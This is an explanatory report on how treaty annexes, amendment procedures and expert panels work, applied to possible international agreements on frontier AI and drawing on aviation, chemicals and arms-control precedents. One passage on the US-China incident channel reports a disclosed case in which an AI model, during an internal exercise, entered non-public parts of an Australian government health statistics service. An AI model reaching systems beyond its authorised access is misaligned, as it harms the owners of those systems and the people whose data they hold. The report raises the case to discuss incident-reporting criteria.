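# Technical annexes and expert authority in international AI agreements

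## What a treaty annex is and what "binding" means

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Many treaties have articles, which contain the main promises, and one or more annexes, which usually contain technical material such as lists of substances, numerical limits and test methods. Technical material goes out of date, so treaties often let governments change an annex by an easier procedure than they need for an article. Some also give a committee of experts a formal role in making the change. Governments have set up such arrangements for hazardous chemicals, vehicle parts, civil aviation and many other subjects.

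People who draft agreements on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) are interested in the same arrangements. No treaty in force limits the development of such models. Any treaty that did so would depend on technical judgements, such as how much computing power is too much and which tests count. Experts might need to revise these judgements every few months, while governments can take years to ratify a treaty. How far a treaty can hand those revisions to experts depends on how treaties bind states.

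### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty that sets the basic rules for treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text. At a conference, this takes a two-thirds vote unless they choose another rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state. For example, according to the World Health Organization (WHO), its member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. That vote alone did not oblige any state to follow the agreement.

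Some treaties bind a state as soon as its representative signs. Many others also require ratification, and for these the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* says that signature "does not establish consent to be bound". A state that signs such a treaty must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

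Ratification is how a state consents to a treaty, normally by depositing a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty. Many constitutions require a vote in parliament first. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty may not be in force, because most large treaties need a minimum number of ratifications. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a UN handbook for treaty drafters, gives the examples of the convention against the financing of terrorism, which required 22, and the statute of the International Criminal Court, which required 60.

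Signature, ratification and entry into force can be far apart in time, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many states a treaty binds. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, has a framework convention on AI that covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Union signed in September 2024 but did not ratify until 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. In June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed signatures but no ratifications for Canada and Japan, and a ratification but no date of entry into force for the EU.

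"Binding" means that once a treaty is in force for a state, that state has a legal duty to the other parties to carry it out in good faith, and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. This duty does not guarantee enforcement. The main remedy in the Vienna Convention is to let other parties suspend or end the treaty, under certain conditions, after a serious breach. A treaty also creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Treaties of this kind bind governments rather than companies, so a government that had promised to limit AI training would have to pass or apply a national law to limit developers, and the treaty would not limit developers in countries outside it.

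### Why an ordinary amendment leaves some states behind

Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, every party to a treaty may take part in negotiating an amendment, but the amendment binds only those that consent to it.

Suppose an AI treaty forbids its parties to allow any training run above a compute threshold unless inspectors are present. The threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and is set at 10²⁶. Some years later, most parties want to lower it to 10²⁵. State A ratifies the amendment, but State B does not. A must now observe the lower limit in its relations with the other states that accepted it, while B may still permit uninspected runs ten times as large. The old limit still applies between A and B. A state that joins later normally becomes a party to the amended treaty, and also to the unamended one in its dealings with B. This makes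 the lower safety limit close to useless, because the riskiest training could move to B, and A might foresee this and hesitate to ratify.

The United Nations handbook describes this pattern as the general tendency and attributes it to states' reluctance to be bound by changes they have not accepted. In one of its examples, the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child agreed in 1995 to enlarge its supervisory committee from ten experts to eighteen. The amendment entered into force in November 2002, after two thirds of the parties had accepted it, and by its terms bound only those that had. Read literally, the committee would have had ten members for some states and eighteen for others. In practice, the parties treated the change as binding on all. They had little choice because a committee can have only one size, whereas two compute thresholds can apply to different states indefinitely.

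### The legal status of an annex

An annex is normally part of the treaty. The Vienna Convention counts annexes as part of a treaty's text for purposes of interpretation, and many treaties remove any doubt with a clause of their own. Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, annexes form "an integral part" of the convention, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 has a similar clause. A state that exceeds a binding limit in an annex therefore breaks the treaty just as if the figure stood in an article. (Drafters can attach a document that is only guidance, but they need to make that clear in the text.)

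Drafters put numbers, lists and test methods in annexes partly for convenience, since specialists can negotiate them separately and the articles stay readable. The larger reason is that these details can then change at a different pace from the treaty's obligations. In the invented AI treaty, an article would forbid uninspected training above "the threshold in Annex A". Annex A would contain the figure of 10²⁶, the method for counting operations and perhaps the tests that inspectors run. The parties could then lower the figure without changing the article.

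Governments usually limit what an annex may contain. The Rotterdam Convention restricts its annexes to "procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters", and any annex that parties add to the Kyoto Protocol must keep to lists, forms and other descriptive material. These limits make it easier for governments to accept a looser procedure for annexes, because the procedure then covers only matters they regard as minor.

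Many annexes are important, though. Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol holds the emission targets of individual countries. Although it looks like a table of numbers, the drafters excluded it from the easier procedure and required the written consent of the country concerned for any change. More recently, the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogens is meant to secure the fast sharing of dangerous pathogens and, in return, fair access to the resulting vaccines and medicines. Governments adopted the agreement without the annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target for finalizing it. Definitions are also in dispute. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, described talks in September 2026 on the term "pathogen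 with pandemic potential". The draft still left open whether the term should exclude influenza viruses. States were also negotiating who would sit on the annex's advisory group and to whom it would report.

A compute threshold would probably resemble these two annexes more than a list of forms, because the number chosen determines which companies and countries the treaty restrains.

### Easier procedures as consent given in advance

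Moving a figure into an annex does not by itself make it easier to change. If a treaty has no procedure for amending its annexes, the ordinary rules apply, according to the United Nations handbook. The convention against the financing of terrorism has a special procedure for amending its annex, a list of related treaties, but an addition still binds only the states that ratify it.

An annex is easier to amend than the rest of a treaty only if the treaty says so, and the Vienna Convention allows this. Article 40's rules on amendment apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and Article 11 lets states express consent by any means they agree on. A state that ratifies a treaty with a special procedure for amending its annex consents to that procedure, so later changes made under it bind the state.

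Treaties vary greatly in how much control over later changes a state gives up in advance. A 1958 agreement on vehicle parts uses tacit acceptance, meaning that a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then. Under this agreement, a single objection within three months from any party that applies the regulation defeats the proposal. For most annexes to the Rotterdam Convention, a state can opt out of a change, which still binds the others. After the conference of the parties adopts the change, each state has a year to give notice that it cannot accept it. Changes to Annex III, the convention's list of chemicals, require consensus at the conference and then bind every party from a date the conference sets.

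The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, has two procedures for making changes. An ordinary amendment needs a majority vote with no votes against at a special conference, then ratification by every state that voted for it. Administrative or technical changes to certain parts can go instead to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states. If the council recommends a change and no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a state objects, the change goes to the full conference, which also decides, if necessary, whether the matter is technical. Even the easier procedure is slow by the standards of AI, since an unopposed change would need about a year to enter into force if each stage took its full time.

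A weakness of consent in advance is that nobody knows what the later rule will be. A parliament that approved the hypothetical AI treaty would have voted on a threshold of 10²⁶ and a way of changing it, but could be bound years later by a threshold it never debated. The UN's lawyers warn in the handbook that amendments binding on all parties can cause some states difficulties under domestic law. Limits on what can be amended, objection periods and opt-outs all reduce that difficulty, but they also make amendments slower or the rules less uniform.

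### Three kinds of expert group

When experts take part in such a procedure, it matters whom they represent. Some serve in a personal capacity, which means that they speak for themselves. The International Coffee Agreement of 2000, for example, required members of a panel on trade disputes to act "without instructions from any Government". Members of the independent expert committees that monitor human rights treaties also serve in a personal capacity, as do members of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

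Other groups consist of experts whom governments nominate. For a group on verifying nuclear disarmament, the UN Secretary-General invited 25 governments, among them China, Russia and the United States, to name one expert each. The nominees worked in their personal capacity, according to *Group of governmental experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). This made them formally independent, although a government is unlikely to name someone whose views it dislikes. A similar group on preventing an arms race in outer space worked by consensus. Under its mandate, which UNODA reproduces, it worked "without prejudice to national positions in future negotiations", so an expert's agreement did not commit the government that had nominated them.

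Finally, some "governmental experts" are state delegates. The Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons is a negotiating body made up of all the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*. In November 2026 the parties, who decide by consensus, failed to agree on a mandate for a binding treaty because the United States, Russia and others opposed it. They gave the group two years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group with "technical" in its title may not be made up of technical specialists either. UNODA's *Open-Ended Technical Expert Group (OETEG)* only encourages states to include such specialists in their delegations to the technical expert group on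 small arms, which met in June 2026.

A group's name matters much less than who chose its members, whether anyone may instruct them, and whether their agreement commits a government.

### A scale of expert authority

A panel's independence is separate from its legal power. A treaty can give a panel of fully independent scientists a great deal of power over the rules, or none. The table sets out five degrees of power, using the hypothetical threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as an example. "Political body" means the council, commission or conference in which states vote.

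| Step | Legal effect of the experts' act | The invented compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The political body may ignore it. | The experts recommend 10²⁵. The limit stays at 10²⁶ unless the council chooses to act. |
| Trigger action | It obliges or empowers an authority to do something. | The experts warn that models trained below 10²⁶ have become dangerous. The council must meet within 30 days, but may leave the limit alone. |
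| Settle the facts | The political body must accept the finding on technical matters (a determinative finding). | The experts find that models trained with 10²⁵ can help a novice make a pathogen. The council may not dispute this, but chooses the response. |
| Recommend with default approval | The recommendation stands unless the political body musters a set majority against it. | The experts propose 10²⁵. It becomes the limit after 90 days unless two thirds of the council vote it down. |
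| Decide | The experts' act changes the rule. | The experts set the limit at 10²⁵, and it binds the parties from the date they fix. |

The coffee panel belonged on the first step. A majority of members, or members holding a third of the votes, could require the agreement's council to seek the panel's opinion before ruling on a dispute, but the council did not have to follow it.

The steps vary in size more than a table suggests. A trigger that only forces a meeting is a little stronger than advice, but one that suspends training until the council votes otherwise could matter more than a finding of fact. The strength of default approval depends almost entirely on the majority needed to overturn it. If half the council can do so, the experts gain little beyond the advantage of going first, but if nine tenths must agree, the experts come close to deciding.

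Settling the facts is the step most open to misunderstanding. Experts can try to determine by testing whether models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can help a novice make a pathogen. A determinative finding on that question still leaves governments to decide whether the limit should be 10²⁵, which depends on how much risk they accept and what they would give up to reduce it. Drafters can tie the limit to the finding with a formula, such as always setting it at one tenth of the compute of the smallest model to fail a given test. The experts would then set the number in practice while formally reporting only a test result, and governments would have made their choice about risk when they agreed on the formula.

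## What international AI expert bodies may do today

No international expert body has the power to set limits on frontier AI. Most existing bodies rank at or just below "advise", the lowest step of the scale. They differ in whom their members represent and in what they may produce.

| Body | Whom members speak for | What it may produce | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Themselves | A yearly report and shorter briefs, with no policy prescriptions | Just below "advise" |
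| International AI Safety Report | Themselves | A survey of the evidence | Just below "advise" |
| Network of national AI institutes | Their institutes | Shared test methods and joint tests | "Advise" at most |
| Governmental experts on autonomous weapons | Their governments | A draft instrument, by consensus | None, since the members are the negotiating states |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Their governments | Exchanges of views and alerts | The outline of a trigger |

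### The UN panel's mandate

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly's Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. Both must keep to non-military matters.

Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and issue one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Climate scientists work under a similar formula, which normally means experts may set out the likely results of different policies but may not recommend one. In the example of the invented treaty, the panel could report that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP had helped novices to make a pathogen,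 but it could not recommend 10²⁵ as the new limit. The panel therefore has slightly less power than the experts on the "advise" step, who do make recommendations.

The restriction to existing research may matter more. The resolution gives the panel no right to test models, question developers or see unpublished results, so if a company withholds a worrying test result, the panel can learn of it only if someone chooses to disclose it. Members may consult outside experts informally and set up working groups as needed. The panel could therefore form a group on measuring dangerous capabilities, for example, without asking governments first.

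The panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Global Dialogue. The panel therefore has a guaranteed audience, but no government has to reply to it.

The UN Secretary-General runs an open call for members and recommends 40 people to the Assembly, which appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The resolution does not bar people with conflicts of interest, require the UN to publish the disclosures, or name anyone to decide when a member should stand aside.

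The panel's finances and future are uncertain. The UN Secretariat has to support it from existing resources, and the resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members on digital technology, at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. It may also decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The panel's first members serve until 2029, so governments can change or end its mandate during their terms. Members who want the panel to survive might hesitate to publish findings that powerful governments dislike.

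### How the UN chose the members, and why the US objected

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, about 65 for each seat. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2 in early 2026, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. China, Russia and US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Two of the panel's members are American and two are Chinese, the most the resolution allows from one country.

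Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the US mission, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen it. She added, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". Under the resolution, no state cedes authority, because the panel cannot tell a government to do anything. Her objection makes more sense as a warning about later steps, since an agreed scientific assessment is a natural basis for international rules, which the US believes the UN should not make. The US position had not softened by November, when President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

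Ukraine abstained for a narrower reason. It objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation. Other governments still pay attention to members' nationality, even though members serve in a personal capacity.

### The dispute over members' ties to industry

The states that negotiated the resolution disagreed about how independent the panel should be from governments. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel for giving it guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, which fund much of the research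 the panel has to assess.

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members nevertheless have their main jobs at large US technology firms. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel was also connected to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

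That answer is compatible with the resolution, which allows members to have conflicts as long as they disclose them. Some ties are also hard to avoid, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them or have taken money from the same funders. A panel without any of these people would know less. But the UN has no detailed rules with which to show that it is handling the conflicts well. Oweke notes that governments could not agree on an expansive set of principles and adopted a vague text that does not explain how the panel's rules of procedure are to be made. The equivalent bodies on climate and biodiversity each have a plenary of all member states that settles such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

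### The first report and the first Global Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and launched its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. According to the UN's page on the report, its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The findings cover seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and the management of AI systems. The report also describes a problem for governments, which need evidence to act but may find it is too late once the evidence is clear.

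Four months is very fast for an international assessment. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the climate panel takes six or seven years over each cycle and the biodiversity body about three. Much of that time goes on review, and governments also approve the summaries. The AI panel's reports go through less checking, and its thematic briefs through less still. Governments also have less stake in the AI panel's report because they have not approved any of it. A state that has approved a climate summary cannot easily disown it.

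Delegates to the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after the report came out. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The common theme was access to AI technology. Delegations often called for some coordination of regulation, but said very little about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security.

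The Dialogue cannot adopt rules, and its formal product is a summary by its two co-chairs. The next session, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly larger task. Its co-chairs will consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into the Assembly's review. The panel's next annual report is due in time for that session, giving the panel its first opportunity to influence a negotiated text.

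### The International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and narrower in subject. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers control the content. The second full edition came out in February 2026. Like the UN panel's report, it surveys evidence and does not recommend particular policies. No treaty or General Assembly resolution backs it, so it continues only as long as governments choose to fund it.

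The two efforts overlap. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who sits on the UN panel, issued a joint message when the panel's preliminary report came out. The Safety Report is probably more useful to a treaty negotiator because it concentrates on general-purpose AI and its risks, while the UN panel covers seven areas. But the UN panel has the stronger claim to represent the whole world.

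Several governments also have institutes that test advanced models. Their international network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare test methods and run joint exercises. They include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. The network cannot order a company to submit a model or delay a release. Some members get access to unreleased models by agreement with developers, which gives them better information than the UN panel has.

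None of these bodies can trigger official action by issuing a warning, a power that the EU's scientific panel on AI has within the EU.

### Autonomous weapons: experts with a veto

Unlike the UN panel, the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons may draft an international instrument, because its members are state delegates, each with a veto. The November 2026 review conference, which set the group's new mandate, illustrates how the need for consensus affects a text.

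In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol, a binding addition to the existing weapons convention, over fifteen days of talks in 2027 and another fifteen in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). According to JURIST, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

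The wording then weakened through the last night of the conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes this in detail from the point of view of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. On Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what that was. It became a plain protocol, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both ideas. By half past three the group's task was to "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions were gone.

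In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement", but admitted that the glass was either half full or half empty. The group will now write substantive provisions and recommend whether they should be binding. Because a recommendation by consensus needs Russia and the United States to agree, the group cannot press either government as independent scientists might.

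The group deals with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and the UN panel's mandate excludes military AI. Neither mandate covers other military uses of frontier models, such as planning operations or analysing intelligence.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, and their arrangement is between governments, with no independent experts. At earlier talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not outlast the Biden administration, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for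 the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the US side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the first meeting to aim to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. An agreed definition would help any later treaty, because a limit on frontier models means little if the two main states apply it to different models.

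At a summit in Washington in September, the US and Chinese leaders announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November", while China called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November". The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese statement kept "AI". The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), so the channel rests on a political promise.

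Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China were expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these topics.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public documents still did not specify who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models.

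A recent case shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. It found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The US government might reasonably regard this as a matter between a company and Australia. The Chinese government might want to know that a US model had entered a foreign government's system, since the next system could be Chinese. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

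Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the scope first as "any military decisions" and then as "major" military actions and operations. Either version goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but the first is much broader, because an army makes thousands of small decisions for every major operation.

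It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue held its November round. The governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen concerned what the two presidents had agreed, and he reported no progress on staffing, thresholds or duties. A trigger in a treaty needs a defined event, a person with authority to report it and a duty that follows, and for now the incident channel lacks these.

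### The case for keeping these bodies advisory, and the case for more power

US opposition is the most practical reason for leaving the UN panel as it is. A body with power over frontier AI would achieve little without the United States, which voted against a panel that cannot even recommend a policy. Limiting the panel's powers did not win American support, which weakens this argument, but it may have won support elsewhere. Russia voted for the panel, then later the same year refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the weapons mandate. A panel with power to set limits would probably have received far fewer than 117 votes.

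Advisory status also protects the AI panel's independence. Governments leave its text alone partly because it doesn't commit them to anything. The climate panel's reports have no legal force either, but governments approve the summaries, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. If an AI finding could lower a compute threshold, governments would want to see the drafts and would fight much harder over who sat on the panel. Conflicts of interest would also matter more, because a member employed by an AI company could make or save the company a great deal of money by voting on a limit. That member can do only limited damage to a survey of published research, since readers can check the sources.

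One argument for giving the panel more power is its own warning that clear evidence may arrive too late. A yearly report to a two-day meeting does not shorten the delay between a discovery and a government's response. The weapons talks suggest how long that delay can be. In November, Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a treaty, complained that states had agreed to talk about the subject "for the 14th year". Another argument is that a panel that may only review existing research depends on what developers publish, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold the results that matter most.

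These arguments are compatible because they concern different powers. There is a strong case for caution about letting the panel set a limit. That case is weak if the panel could only ask developers for unpublished safety results, or if governments only had to answer its warnings in writing, because governments would still make every decision. Clear rules on conflicts of interest would have to come first, since companies could fairly refuse to show confidential results to a panel that included their competitors' employees.

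The General Assembly could write such rules and ask for such cooperation when it reviews the panel in its 82nd session. It could not compel cooperation, because Assembly resolutions on subjects like this are recommendations. A legal duty to share test results or answer a warning would need a treaty, and the Council of Europe's AI convention shows where negotiations might be hardest. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) found that the convention's drafters reached agreement partly by allowing exemptions for the regulation of private companies and for national security. In a treaty on frontier AI, the same exemptions would cover most of what the experts would need to see.

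## Technical rules that take effect unless states object

Ratification is too slow for rules about cockpit recorders or lifeboat drills, so several treaties use tacit acceptance, in which a change binds states from a set date unless enough of them object first. These treaties differ in how many objections block a change and in whether a single state can opt out of a change that binds the others.

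| Treaty | Who adopts or recommends a change | What stops it for every state | Can one state stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention (aviation) | Two thirds of the Council (27 of 40 states) | Disapproval by a majority of members (97 of 193) | Yes, by filing a "difference" |
| SOLAS (ship safety) | Two thirds of the parties voting in a committee | Objections from over a third of parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage | Yes, by objecting |
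| Chemical Weapons Convention | An Executive Council of 41 states | One objection, which sends the change to the full conference | No |
| Whaling convention | Three quarters of the votes cast | Nothing, once the vote has passed | Yes, by objecting |

### From expert committee to binding aviation standard

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. The convention's 19 annexes cover subjects from pilots' licences to aircraft noise. They contain binding standards and non-binding recommended practices.

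In March 2026 ICAO adopted stricter limits on the noise and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new aircraft. The figures came from its Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection, a group of specialists nominated by governments. Manufacturers, airlines and environmental groups attend as observers. In early 2025, at the end of a three-year work cycle, the committee recommended making CO2 limits 10 per cent stricter for large aeroplanes and 3 per cent for small ones, according to ICAO's *Emissions Technical* (2025). These limits would apply to new designs from the end of 2031, and a separate limit would apply from 2035 to types already in production. The committee also recommended lowering noise limits by 6 decibels for large aeroplanes and 2 for small ones from 2029.

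A draft standard normally goes next to the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body. Governments nominate the commission's members and ICAO's Council appoints them, but the members are supposed to use their own professional judgement. The commission reviews the draft, ICAO asks all member states for comments, and the commission then reviews the draft again in light of the replies. ICAO sent its letters requesting comments on the noise and CO2 limits in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026).

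The Council, the political body here, adopted the standards on 27 March 2026. The main figures in ICAO's *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards* are the ones the committee had recommended a year earlier, although the committee only advises. This is weaker evidence of deference to experts than it looks, because governments had already bargained over the numbers through the people they sent to the committee.

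Member states then had until 3 August 2026 to register disapproval. On that date the amendments became "effective", meaning that they joined the annex unless a majority had disapproved. They become "applicable" on 1 January 2027, when states have to start applying them. Governments also have to put the standards into domestic law. *NPA 2026-02* (2026), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), proposes the necessary changes to EU rules.

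### How many states it takes

Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, the Council can adopt or amend an annex by a two-thirds vote. States then have at least three months to disapprove, and the Council may allow longer. Stopping a rule takes disapprovals from a majority of the 193 member states, which is 97. The Council had 36 members when it voted on the noise and CO2 limits, so it needed 24 votes. It has had 40 since 20 November 2026, when member states elected Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye to four new seats (ATC News' *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (2026)), so adoption now takes 27 votes.

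Twenty-seven states, or 14 per cent of the membership, can therefore adopt a standard that takes 97 states to undo. Stopping a standard before adoption is much easier, since 14 Council members can defeat it by withholding their votes. The convention also requires member states to give adequate representation on the Council to the states of chief importance in air transport. The big aviation powers can therefore vote on standards in the Council and have little need of the objection period. The leading AI states would probably insist on similar seats in any body that could change a compute threshold.

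Adding the four new seats required an amendment to the convention's articles, which states had to ratify. Governments signed it on 6 October 2016, and it came into force on 12 June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify, according to ICAO's *International community enhances governance global aviation*. That took almost ten years, while the noise and CO2 limits took effect just over four months after the Council vote.

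But tacit acceptance speeds up only the last part of the process. ICAO's experts agreed to develop the first CO2 standard for aircraft in February 2010, and the Council adopted it in March 2017 (International Airport Review, *ICAO Council adopts new CO2 emissions standard for aircraft*, 2017). Narrower changes can be quicker to apply. A working group of ICAO's Communications Panel produced an amendment on data links between pilots and controllers, which took effect on 3 August 2026 and applied from 26 November, according to *Summary of Amendments Amendment 95 to Annex 10 Vol II* (2026), a notice from Fiji's aviation authority, CAAF. An AI treaty that copied Article 90 could still be too slow if its experts worked in three-year cycles.

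### Filing a difference

Article 38 of the Chicago Convention lets a state depart from a standard that it cannot block. A state that finds compliance impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022) explains that, for an amendment, the convention allows 60 days from adoption. ICAO's letters can set later dates. For a 2025 amendment on radio frequencies, ICAO asked for disapprovals before 4 August and differences before 27 October (ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume V* (2025)). A disapproval counts towards blocking the rule for all states, while a difference exempts only the state that files it. A difference does not need other states' approval and need not expire.

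Under Article 33, other states must recognise an aircraft's airworthiness certificate or a pilot's licence only if the rules behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A government that opts out of too many standards may find that its airlines cannot fly abroad. The convention allows no differences from ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas, where they apply to everyone.

Some differences reflect a serious disagreement about policy. The EU's emissions trading law does not match ICAO's carbon offsetting scheme for international flights, so EU member states have filed differences from the offsetting standard, in wording that EU Monitor reproduces. The EU usually favours uniform aviation rules, but it opted out where the ICAO standard conflicted with legislation it cared about more.

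Many governments neither comply fully nor notify ICAO of their differences. In July 2013 the Council told member states in ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* that the notification of differences "remains far from satisfactory". It relied on ICAO's safety audits, which found that most of the states at fault had no effective procedure for identifying differences. Fifty-two per cent of the audited states had no formal training programme for the staff involved. ICAO was also slow to publish states' differences, taking an average of 22 months after the amendment became applicable for some annexes, and 45 months in the worst case. Until then, an airline had no easy way to learn from ICAO which rules a foreign government had declined to follow.

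Some deadlines were also impossible to meet. *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, a United States paper of August 2022, criticized application dates that were "not achievable from the outset" worldwide. Its examples included equipment for tracking aircraft in distress and cockpit recorders that store 25 hours of sound. Manufacturers first had to design the equipment, and regulators had to write rules for it. The problem persists, since challenges with application dates were on the agenda of the Council session that adopted the noise and CO2 limits.

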